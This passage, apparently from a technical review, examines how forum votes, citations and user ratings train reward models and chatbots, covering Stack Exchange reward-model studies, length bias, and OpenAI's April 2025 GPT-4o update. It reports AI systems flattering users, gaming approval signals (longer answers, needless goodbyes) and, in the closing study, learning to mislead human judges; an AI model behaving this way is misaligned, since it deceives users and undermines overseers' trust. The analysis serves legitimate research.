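A decline in voting would make old mistakes harder to correct, because scores add up over an answer's life. Suppose an insecure answer has a score of 40 and a better one arrives ten years later. The new answer can overtake the old one if 100 people still vote on the page and most prefer it, but not if only ten people vote, even if they all choose it. If fewer newcomers earned the right to vote, established users would also cast a larger share of the votes. These users may know more, but they may also share more habits and assumptions. Stack Overflow's free votes for newcomers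 work against this shift.

### How an AI search system reuses the votes

Forum scores can also affect people who never open the forum. Reddit Answers is an AI search feature that finds Reddit discussions, selects comments from them, and writes a single answer with quotations and links. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited it in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* by comparing the comments it used with those it left out.

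The researchers took a year of posts from 20 communities where people ask for advice or support on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. A language model shortened the posts into 10,000 search questions, 500 from each community. The researchers submitted each question three times and collected 30,000 answers. They then downloaded the full discussions that the system cited, which contained 14.68 million comments.

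Repeating the questions showed that the answers depended heavily on the search step. For questions from the larger communities, two runs found exactly the same discussions 42% of the time. The answers were nearly identical in about 90% of those cases, but almost never when the discussions differed. For smaller communities, the runs found the same discussions only 25% of the time.

The system found high-scoring posts more often. Every question came from a real post, so the researchers could check whether that post appeared among the sources. It did for 36% of questions from larger communities and 43% from smaller ones. A post with twice the score had roughly 16% higher odds of appearing if it came from a larger community, and roughly 11% higher odds if it came from a smaller one.

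Scores mattered much more in the choice of comments. The median selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its discussion, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Goyal and colleagues estimated the separate contribution of each feature by comparing comments within the same discussion. A rise of one standard deviation in a comment's score rank multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 10% chance to about 24%. Replying directly to the post instead of to another comment nearly doubled the odds. Earlier and longer comments were also more likely to be selected. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected.

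These figures don't prove that the system uses the scores. A comment that answers the question well may attract votes and be selected by the search system for the same reason. The researchers repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the post, and calculated how strongly an unmeasured factor such as relevance would have to affect selection to explain the results. Their main findings on visibility held up in both checks. They did not test whether the selected comments were more accurate than the rest.

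### Whether voters and the system reward the same language

Goyal and colleagues also compared the language that predicted high scores with the language that predicted selection by the system. The last column below shows how much of the link between language and selection remained after they accounted for a comment's score, timing and place in the thread.

| Language in the comment | Relation to community votes | Change in odds of selection | Change after accounting for visibility |
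|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Higher scores | +49% | +21% |
| Personal experience | Lower scores | −21% | −14% |
| Positive emotion | Lower scores | −20% | −8% |
| Toxic | Slightly higher scores | No clear change | −5% |

The percentages are for a rise of one standard deviation in each kind of language. Voters and the system both favoured formal comments over personal ones, but the system wasn't only copying the votes, since score, timing and place accounted for only 37% of its lean against personal experience. Voters slightly rewarded toxic language, while the system avoided it among equally visible comments, and the two tendencies roughly cancelled out.

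Reddit Answers removed most of the remaining personal language when it wrote the final answer. In a comparison on 1,000 of the questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of Reddit Answers' text. The figure was about 0.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.9% for GPT-5, two OpenAI models that answered the same questions using web search. Reddit Answers had the lowest share, although it was the one that drew on people's own accounts.

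Some of this change is unavoidable, since a search system has no experiences of its own to report. But someone who reads the comment "I changed jobs and regretted it" knows that the evidence is one person's experience. If the system turns it into "changing jobs can lead to regret", the reader can no longer tell whether the claim comes from one person or hundreds.

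## Reward models trained on forum votes

Forum votes partly reflect an answer's relevance and correctness, but also its length, its position and early luck. A reward model trained on votes could learn any of these. To find out which, researchers test the model on pairs of answers that they can judge in some other way, for example because one answer contains a planted error. They usually measure accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher, which would be 50% for random guessing.

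### Votes as an extra stage of training

In 2021, Askell and colleagues wanted reward models that could learn from a few thousand expensive human comparisons. They added a stage they called preference model pre-training between ordinary language training and the final fine-tuning on those comparisons. There, the model learned from millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that undid suspected vandalism. For the forums, the researchers put vote counts on a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 2 votes to 4 is as large as that from 200 to 400.

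They then fine-tuned the models on seven small tasks, which included choosing the better of two summaries, picking the most sensible continuation of a story and making moral judgements. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models still gained, but by less. These tasks have little in common with answering forum questions, so the models must have learned something fairly general from the forum pairs.

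The form of the labels also mattered. Suppose answer A to the Python question has more votes than answer B. The obvious method trains the model to score A above B. Askell and colleagues got better results by turning each pair into two separate judgements:

- Answer A with the label "good" should score higher than answer A with the label "bad".
- Answer B with the label "bad" should score higher than answer B with the label "good".

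A model that learns from good/bad labels never has to rank one answer against another. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models that had learned from these labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models that had learned from rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the difference was 2 points.

This surprised some of the researchers, because reward models are supposed to rank answers. They proposed that a model trained on rankings places every text on one scale of forum popularity. A new task may need a very different order, so fine-tuning has to "unscramble" the old one first. Good/bad labels, in their account, produce looser scores that are easier to change. An experiment with artificial data supported this explanation. If it is right, a ranking by votes contains a good deal of information that is specific to the forum and hinders training for other tasks.

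Askell and colleagues also tried replacing the lower-scoring Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model. On the story and summary tasks, which both contain machine-written text, this worked better than pairing two human comments. Results on the moral judgements were mixed. This was an early sign that a reward model trained to compare people's answers may not be prepared to judge a chatbot's.

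Other developers soon made forum votes easy to reuse. Stanford Human Preferences is a public dataset of preferences taken from Reddit votes. StackLLaMA, a project of the AI company Hugging Face, included a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Stack Exchange.

### What votes between human answers leave out

A team at Microsoft tested how far upvotes alone could take a reward model. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, collected 905,000 Stack Exchange questions and trained a small model with 220 million parameters. Instead of the Bradley–Terry loss, they used one that takes account of the size of the lead:

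loss = max(0, λ − (r_A − r_B)), where λ = log₁₀(votes for A / votes for B)

If answer A has 40 votes and answer B has 12, the margin λ is 0.52. The loss is zero when A's score is at least 0.52 higher than B's, and the pair then has no effect on training. Vote counts of 400 and 120 give the same margin.

The model trained on upvotes was tested on pairs of answers from WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. In the 17,622 pairs where people had stated a clear preference, the model agreed with them 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched their preference 56.7% of the time, and StackLLaMA's much larger reward model matched it 56.1% of the time.

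The upvote model did even worse on 500 difficult research questions answered by several language models. At least three people compared each pair of answers, and the model agreed with their majority only 38.3% of the time. People preferred GPT-4's answer to that of ChatGPT, its weaker predecessor, 94% of the time, and the model agreed with the majority on 28% of those pairs. An accuracy so far below 50% means that the model had learned to favor features more common in the machine-written answers people liked less. Rosset and colleagues blame differences in style between human and machine writing, noise in the votes, and the lack of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange.

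A simplified reward model shows why the last of these matters. Suppose it scores answers by two features:

r = a × detail + b × relevance

Training depends only on the difference between two scores:

r_A − r_B = a × (difference in detail) + b × (difference in relevance)

On a well-moderated forum, nearly every answer addresses the question, so the two answers in nearly every pair are about equally relevant. The weight on relevance, b, then has almost no effect on the loss, and training does little to increase it. The resulting model may predict forum votes well and still give a high score to a detailed answer to some other question. More votes of the same kind would not help. The same problem arises with any fault that forum answers rarely have, such as invented facts in the smooth, well-organised text that chatbots can produce.

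To teach the model relevance, Rosset and colleagues found ten similar questions for each question and used about 40 of the answers to those as rejected examples. They picked popular answers more often, so the off-topic answers were about as long and well written as the real ones. The model could distinguish them only by whether they fitted the question.

They also added several types of machine-written pairs. In one type, ChatGPT answered the same question with and without search results, and the answer that used the search results counted as better. Other types paired good answers with ones containing deliberate falsehoods or irrelevant evidence, or combined the two top-voted human answers into one. The table shows the effect of adding each type of pair to the ones before it.

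| Training pairs | Ranking score on Stack Exchange | Agreement on WebGPT pairs | Agreement on research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 31.2 | 51.1% | 38.3% |
| Plus off-topic answers | 64.3 | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Plus answers with and without search results | 65.5 | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Plus all other machine-written pairs | 64.6 | 58.1% | 66.8% |

A question scores 100 if the model ranks its top-voted answer first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on, and the ranking score is the average over all questions. Training the model to reject off-topic answers doubled this score. But each test question came with about four answers of its own and 40 from related questions, so much of the improvement must come from rejecting answers to other questions. The doubled score is little evidence of whether the model got better at choosing between a question's own answers.

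The other two columns confirm that the fix was narrow. With off-topic answers in its training, the model was still no better than the length rule on the WebGPT pairs, and its agreement on the research questions fell slightly. It beat chance on those questions only once its training included machine-written answers. It then agreed with people about as often as GPT-4 did (65.4%), although it was a much smaller model.

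In the researchers' other human comparisons, people preferred the top-voted answer to the worst answer to the same question in 79% of 134 pairs, so the votes did contain information about quality. But people preferred ChatGPT's answer to the top-voted one 57% of the time. A model trained only on forum answers therefore had to score text that was often better than the best answer in its training data for a given question, and written in a different style. When a language model merged the two top-voted answers, people preferred the result to the top-voted answer 80% of the time. In a separate test, the upvote model scored the merged answer higher only 26% of the time.

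However, agreement with these raters isn't the same as accuracy. They chose the top-voted human answer over a polished ChatGPT answer with planted falsehoods only 61% of the time.

### Comparing forums as sources

*WorldPM*, the 2025 project from Alibaba, is the largest of these training experiments. To choose a forum, Wang and colleagues first trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote.

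The table below gives the accuracy of these models on four tests. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and RM-Bench includes answers with small factual errors. The third test uses questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, science and programming, and the fourth uses votes from Arena.

| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Questions with known answers | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
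| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics site only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 55.1% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Quora, after filtering | 85.4% | 74.4% | 62.9% | 62.2% |

Reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes beat those trained on Reddit or Quora votes on every test. Reddit did better than Quora on some tests and worse on others. Stack Exchange votes on mathematics alone worked about as well as votes from the whole network, even for predicting what Arena users liked, so subject matter does not seem to explain the site's lead. Wang and colleagues attribute it to stricter quality control.

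After filtering, the Quora data worked as well as the Stack Exchange data. The researchers scored every pair with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and removed those where it disagreed with the voters. One interpretation is that Quora has many good pairs mixed in with bad ones. But the filtering model had an accuracy of 91.9% on RewardBench, and keeping only the pairs it agreed with also transferred some of its preferences to the new model.

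Wang and colleagues then trained models on the forum pairs that the filter would have removed. Training on the pairs where the filter disagreed most strongly with the voters gave a RewardBench accuracy of 15.8%, well below chance. The researchers argue that these votes express genuine preferences that differ from the filter's rankings, and they left the Stack Exchange data unfiltered for the main experiment. But the voters may have just chosen worse answers. The experiment can't settle this, because training on pairs selected for disagreement with a good reward model would teach the opposite of that model's rankings whatever the voters' reasons. Expert labels on a sample of the disputed pairs would be more informative.

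The size of the lead mattered less than expected from the jury theorem. Pairs with a lead of 1 or 2 votes were about as useful for training as pairs with a lead of 11 or more. Training on the small leads gave lower accuracy on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%), higher accuracy on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%), and almost the same accuracy on the Arena votes. Part of the reason may be that random errors in single pairs cancel out across hundreds of thousands of pairs. Large leads also tend to belong to old or much-viewed answers, so they may reflect exposure more than quality.

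### Fifteen million pairs

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. As training went on, they measured the loss on test pairs of three kinds. The results were very different:

- **Flawed answers.** One answer in each pair contained a factual error, missed the point or was incomplete, though it was often well written. All three models kept improving. The loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage.
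- **Questions with known answers.** The smallest model did not improve on any of the six tests, which covered programming, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The middle model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest improved on all six.
- **Subjective preferences.** The labels came from Arena voters, from trained annotators (a dataset called HelpSteer2) or from GPT-4. More data did not help any of the models, and the largest was no better than the middle one.

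The progress on flawed answers is good evidence that forum votes contain information about correctness. Nobody labelled the 15 million pairs for correctness, yet the models learned to score correct answers higher. Size probably matters because a reward model can only reward qualities it can detect. A small model that cannot follow a proof cannot learn that voters prefer valid proofs, while a large one may need only a weak signal in the votes to learn this.

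These results are consistent with the study of Java security answers, which found that scores were almost no help in telling whether code was secure. The programming tests check whether a program gives the right output, and forum readers notice when it doesn't. Voters could miss a flaw that leaves the program working, and a reward model trained on their votes could fail to detect it too.

The training loss of the largest model also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. They report it for a single training run, so it may not happen in others.

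### Learning length first

Longer answers on Stack Exchange tend to have slightly more upvotes. Wang and colleagues think this is natural because longer answers often take more effort. Burghardt and colleagues' voting records suggest instead that answers attract votes by taking up more of the page. Either way, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length.

Wang and colleagues measured this by dividing their test pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. When voters had preferred the longer one, the model was 82% accurate very early in training and stayed there. On the other pairs, its accuracy was only 57% at first and rose slowly with more data. A model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so this one was already using other features, but it relied heavily on length.

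In the researchers' explanation of this pattern, the model learns to use length at once because length is easy to detect and usually predicts the preferred answer. The pairs that length predicts wrongly then account for much of the remaining loss. To reduce it further, the model has to find features that explain both these pairs and the ones length predicts correctly.

Length was more strongly linked to the reward models' choices than to the voters' own, so the models exaggerated the voters' preference for long answers. More data and larger models reduced the exaggeration but did not eliminate it, and nothing in the training pushed the models to favor length less than the voters did. Formatting such as headings and bold text had a similar but smaller effect.

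Rosset and colleagues found that adding machine-written answers can introduce its own style bias. Their 7-billion-parameter model tended to overfit to the style and length of ChatGPT's answers when it was trained to give every machine-written pair the same gap in scores. Having GPT-4 set the size of each gap seemed to reduce the problem.

### Why agreement with users stopped improving

Wang and colleagues suggest that the lack of progress on subjective tests is partly due to the labels. As the reward model relies less on style, it disagrees more often with people who vote for long, heavily formatted answers, and each disagreement is scored as an error. In their example from Arena, a user asked whether, for all integers, a + c must divide b + d if a divides b and c divides d. This is false, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The user voted for an answer that claimed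 to prove the statement. WorldPM gave the higher score to the other answer, which contained this counterexample.

To test the idea, the researchers adjusted for style, much as Arena does on its own leaderboard. They predicted each label from two things together, the difference in the reward model's scores and the difference in the answers' style:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α × difference in scores + β × difference in style)

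Style here means length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. α and β take the values that best fit the labels. If longer answers win more often in the labels than the reward model's scores predict, including style will improve the predictions. It did for the Arena votes and the GPT-4 labels, and the improvement grew with more training and larger models. It made little difference for the labels from trained annotators, who had worked under strict quality control.

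The results of two automatic tests also fit the explanation. In both, WorldPM chose the best of 256 answers to each question, and an AI judge compared the chosen answers with another model's. WorldPM chose shorter answers as its training went on, which helped in Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to favor concise answers. Results there kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. In AlpacaEval, the judge is instructed only to pick the best answer from a human perspective, and longer answers tended to win. The largest WorldPM model did best on that test after only 0.6 million pairs.

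But style cannot be the whole explanation. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the Arena votes, but more data still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. The trained annotators' labels are stronger evidence against it, because they hardly depended on style and WorldPM still did not get better at predicting them.

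The alternative explanation is that forum votes leave out much of what chatbot users want. Stack Exchange users rarely ask for a poem, a friendly tone or a reply that continues a conversation, so their votes can't show which poem or reply is better. A comparison in *WorldPM* gives this some support. The 7-billion-parameter model matched 62.8% of Arena votes after training on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs, and 65.5% after training on RLHFlow, a general collection of about 800,000 preference pairs. The difference is small, and the training settings were not identical.

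Some of the shortfall may also be unavoidable, because each Arena label is one person's choice and another person might have chosen differently. No reward model in the study matched more than 69% of these votes, so 63% may be closer to the practical limit than it looks.

Both explanations are probably right about some of the labels. In the expert check by Chiang and colleagues, Arena voters disagreed with experts in roughly a fifth of cases, and a reward model should not learn to copy the voters' mistakes. But the lack of progress on the annotators' labels suggests that votes on technical questions, however many are collected, don't capture something that people value in a chatbot.

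### What remains after fine-tuning

Developers would not normally use WorldPM on its own. Like Askell and colleagues, Wang and colleagues treat training on votes as preparation for fine-tuning on better labels. They fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on datasets of different sizes, with and without first training it on forum votes, and adjusted the results for style. The table compares results for the smallest dataset, the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs labeled by trained annotators, and the largest, RLHFlow.

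| Test | 7,000 pairs, no forum stage | 7,000 pairs after forum stage | 800,000 pairs, no forum stage | 800,000 pairs after forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 83.0% |
| Programming | 60.8% | 69.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Misleading answers | 83.1% | 89.8% | 87.9% | 87.5% |

The forum stage helped most when other data was scarce, as Askell and colleagues had also found. It helped more with correctness than with predicting users' preferences. Wang and colleagues report relative gains, so their 14% improvement in programming is a rise of 8.5 percentage points, from 60.8% to 69.3%. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 5 million forum pairs. Wang and colleagues also report better results when they used the fine-tuned reward model to train a policy.

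The middle columns show that on three of the four tests, 800,000 general preference pairs without the forum stage gave better results than 15 million forum pairs followed by 7,000 expert ones. Votes are a good substitute for data that a developer can't afford, but they help less if the developer already has a large preference dataset.

### Safety and social bias

Results on safety were mixed, even after fine-tuning. The larger models became good at recognising harmful replies during the forum stage, but later in training they became worse at judging requests that only sounded dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

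A study by other researchers included WorldPM among 27 reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, turned existing tests of safety, morality and stereotypes into pairs of answers. They examined five leading reward models in detail and listed the rest in an appendix. The 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model was behind all five on two of the three tests with correct answers:

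| Test | WorldPM-72B | Five leading reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe reply to the unsafe one | 75% | 84–92% |
| Prefers the action that follows a social norm | 69% | 88–95% |
| Ethical judgements | 72% | 70–75% |

The low safety result is not surprising, because Stack Exchange voters seldom have to choose between a safe reply and a dangerous one. Rosset and colleagues found the same gap with relevance. A reward model learns little from votes about a difference that forum answers rarely show.

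Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested for stereotyping. WorldPM scored a sentence that expressed a stereotype above one that contradicted it in about 55% of pairs. The figure was about 53% for race, but for religion WorldPM more often favoured the sentence that contradicted the stereotype. In another test, WorldPM had to choose between a stereotypical sentence that followed from the context and an irrelevant one. It chose the sentence that fitted in only about 55% of pairs, compared with 87% to 95% for four of the five leading models.

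That looks like the relevance problem again, but the test's format may be responsible. The researchers gave the models a sentence and a continuation without any instruction. When they added an instruction to continue the text, one of the five leading models chose the fitting sentence 87% of the time, up from 44%. They did not repeat the test with WorldPM. Wang and colleagues tested WorldPM on ordinary questions and answers, and it picked the better answer about 90% of the time in a dataset that included off-topic replies.

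The study's main finding is that a high RewardBench score is an unreliable guide to social bias. The analysis behind this finding excluded WorldPM because it had no published RewardBench score.

### Learning preferences without votes

Some of the benefit of forum training may not come from the votes. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on web pages about mathematics, without votes or other human judgements. They cut the text into passages and split each passage in two. They treated the real second half as the preferred "answer" to the first half, and the second halves of other passages as rejected answers.

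This is close to the off-topic repair by Rosset and colleagues, since both teach the model to recognise which texts belong together. Here, too, difficult examples worked better. The gains in mathematics were more than three times as large when the researchers allowed cuts mid-sentence. They think this was because more of the rejected passages then came from the same document as the real one and were harder to rule out.

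The training used only 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 30 billion for WorldPM. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, still rose by up to 7.7 percentage points on average and by up to 16.1 points in mathematics. It also rose on safety questions, which were unrelated to the training text. These gains are the best reached during training, and Fan and colleagues measured them against models with untrained scoring layers, which any useful reward model would need to outperform.

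The result still leaves unclear how much the votes contribute to WorldPM's performance. Its fine-tuned versions beat models trained without the forum stage, but those models lacked both the votes and the extra training in scoring questions and answers. The votes clearly have some effect, because training on pairs in which they conflicted with a good reward model produced the opposite preferences. To measure how much they add, a developer could train a second model on the same Stack Exchange questions, with answers to other questions as the rejected examples, and compare the two models after identical fine-tuning.

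## What happens when a model is optimised for crowd approval

When a reward model trained to predict crowd votes overrates an existing answer, it makes one wrong prediction. But a policy trained against that reward model learns to write more answers of the kind the model overrates, and it may end up writing answers unlike any that people voted on.

Han and colleagues compared ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained to win hearts. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that version received from real users. When the researchers then trained a chatbot against the same reward model, it received more hearts but also began saying goodbye unnecessarily, because people often press the heart at the end of a conversation.

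### Learning scientific taste from citations

Citations are a kind of vote that researchers cast on each other's papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to train a judge that predicts which of two papers has more citations and a policy that proposes research ideas. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

Older papers and papers in busy fields tend to collect more citations, so the researchers paired preprints from the same narrow subject and about the same time. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 100 and 75 citations, for example, was excluded because the lead was only 25%. This produced 720,341 pairs from papers published through 2024, 83% of them in physics.

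The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and chooses a paper. In training, its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, it sees each pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score about 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

Training raised the accuracy of the main judge, a model with 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general OpenAI model, scored 81.6% without this training. The difference is 11 pairs, too few to show that the judge is better. The test pairs also had wider citation gaps than the training pairs, so accuracy on close pairs is probably lower.

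Part of the improvement came from more consistent answers. The smallest model in the study went from 5.3% to 61.9%. A starting score so far below 25% means that it usually changed its answer when the papers swapped places, so training must have removed a large position bias as well as teaching it about papers. The larger models started with less of this bias.

The judge also improved on tests that differed from its training data:

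| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training papers | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news, social media and policy documents | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%. The judge has evidently learned something that applies across fields and years.

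### Merit or fashion?

A paper may attract citations because it is good, because its subject is fashionable, or because its authors are well known. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected total number of citations. This averages out luck but not fashion, since fashionable papers can be expected to receive more citations. In the prompt, the judge's task is likewise to say which paper has more citations, not which is better. In one published example, the judge's reasoning covers the topic's relevance, "citation momentum" and how quickly the field is changing. These are sensible considerations for predicting citations, but a reviewer assessing the work itself would ignore most of them.

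The researchers ran two controlled comparisons. One used 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer scientist as an author and came from the same subject and quarter of the year. The other used 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were similar in meaning, as measured by a model. Training still improved the accuracy of the two main judges by 8 to 12 percentage points. The judges are not given authors' names, though they might recognise a famous paper from their earlier training. Recognition is unlikely to explain the gains, because they also held for papers published after the underlying models came out.

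These checks make it hard to argue that the judge has learned only which authors, institutions or broad topics are popular. But it may still have learned what is fashionable within a topic, because two papers on training language models can be close in meaning even if only one uses the method that is popular that month. The shared author may also have had more famous collaborators on one paper than on the other.

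The peer-review test is the best evidence that the judge detects merit, because reviewers are supposed to assess the work, not its popularity. But Tong and colleagues chose papers from the top and bottom tenths of the review scores, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Papers that far apart probably differ in both merit and popularity. A more telling test would be whether the judge chooses the better-reviewed paper when it has fewer citations than the other.

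### A tournament for research ideas

To train the policy, Tong and colleagues gave it the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and had it write several follow-up ideas. A judge with 4 billion parameters then compared every idea with every other. An idea's reward was the share of its contests that it won:

reward for an idea = number of wins / (number of ideas − 1)

With four ideas there are six contests, and an idea that beats two of the other three earns 0.67. The average reward in every group is 0.5, regardless of the ideas' quality, and the best of four poor ideas can still earn the full reward of 1. The tournament doesn't need an absolute scale of scientific value, but its rewards don't indicate when none of the policy's ideas is worth pursuing.

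Three strong language models then compared the trained policy's ideas with its ideas from before training and chose the winner by majority vote. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of comparisons on papers from the training period and 83.0% on later ones. Against ideas written by the three strong models, its average win rate rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

Citations explain only part of this success. A policy trained using the 4-billion-parameter judge as it was before any citation training still won 73.0% of contests on papers from the training period. An untrained policy would win about 50% against itself, so roughly three quarters of the gain required no citation data.

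No scientist graded the ideas, and nobody carried them out. Language models provided both the reward and the final evaluation, and they may share a bias towards confident abstracts and ambitious claims. The judge's results are evidence that a model can learn to predict citations. The policy learned to write ideas that other AI models prefer, which is weaker evidence that the ideas would succeed as research.

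### Policies trained on forum votes

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, tried to use Stack Overflow votes to improve GPT Neo, a very small language model with 125 million parameters. They used about 7,000 Python entries. They had no good way to grade generated code, so they excluded any entry with code, links or images, which left out much of what makes a programming answer useful.

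The researchers built two reward models, one that predicted a vote score adjusted for the number of answers to the question and one that learned from preference pairs. For both models, they added 6,872 machine-written answers as examples of poor ones. The models reached 93% and 95% accuracy, far higher than reward models that compare only human answers. But the set of real comparisons had only 1,804 rows, so most of the pairwise model's accuracy could have come from recognising machine-written text.

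Training against the pairwise model failed because the policy began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences, even though the pairwise model was the more accurate of the two reward models. Training against the other model was stable and raised the average reward from 0.13 to 0.19, but the policy's answers hardly became more similar to the forum's. A measure of shared words fell from 0.190 to 0.188, and a measure of similar meaning rose from 0.948 to 0.949.

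Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk consider the method effective, partly because the small model performed about as well on these measures as a version 20 times its size. But the larger version had no training on the forum's answers, and most of the small model's improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, before it was trained on votes. The researchers also marked answers to 100 questions as useful or not, but they used the marks to test the automatic measures and did not report whether training on votes made more of the answers useful.

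A larger experiment better shows what a policy learns from upvotes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens. AI annotators, standing in for people, preferred the new policy's answers to the old one's 58% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the votes and rewarded the policy only for writing answers close to 250 tokens long. This policy won 59% of its comparisons with the original. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original policy won 57%. A win rate of 58% is therefore no evidence that a policy trained on the votes learned anything from them beyond length. The AI annotators may favour length, so these figures don't prove that the longer answers were better or worse.

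The trained policy may still have learned more than to write longer answers. Its answers scored higher than others of similar length, which accounted for about half of the total gain in reward on Stack Exchange questions. The figure was only 2% for a set of general questions with human ratings. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical answers may depend more on features other than length, but also that the Stack Exchange answers were already too close to the length limit to grow much.

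To remove the reward model's preference for length, the researchers balanced the training pairs so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. The model's scores then no longer rose with length, but its accuracy in predicting upvotes fell from 70% to 62%. A developer who judges reward models by how well they predict votes would choose the one that gives longer answers higher scores.

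### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of a chatbot becoming too eager to please followed an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

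In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account, published on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users, and fresher data. One of the changes was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

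OpenAI confirmed that it had added this reward but was more tentative about its effect. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it believed user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened in general.

To establish the cause, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two. Neither account reports such a test or the weight given to thumbs ratings. The first account describes these ratings as a normal part of shaping the model's behaviour, so it isn't clear how much the update departed from earlier practice. The case is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic when its developer adds user approval to its rewards, but it doesn't show how much of the change that reward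 caused.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and ratings and usage from a small group of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update despite the experts' unease because users liked it.

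User approval therefore influenced the update twice, as a reward in training and as a reason for the release. If users press thumbs-up for agreeable answers, a model trained on those ratings will become more agreeable, and the change will look like an improvement in a test that counts the same ratings. The experts' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on user approval, but they were vague, and a company would seldom release anything if it delayed whenever a tester felt uneasy.

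OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat personality and honesty as possible reasons to block a release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing even when user ratings look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and better announcements of small updates. In its first account, it had said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That might catch flattery that users tire of, but satisfaction is still a form of approval and would not reveal mistakes that users never discover.

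### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness together. They gave a model a long passage and a question with two possible answers, and had it choose one and argue for it. They trained the model against a reward model built from Arena votes and, in a second version, against one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. A third experiment used programming problems and, instead of using votes, rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. These tests resembled the quick checks that people had made in a pilot study.

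People then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The 35 readers had three minutes for each question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the ten programmers had ten minutes for each program. All earned more for correct judgements. Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose:

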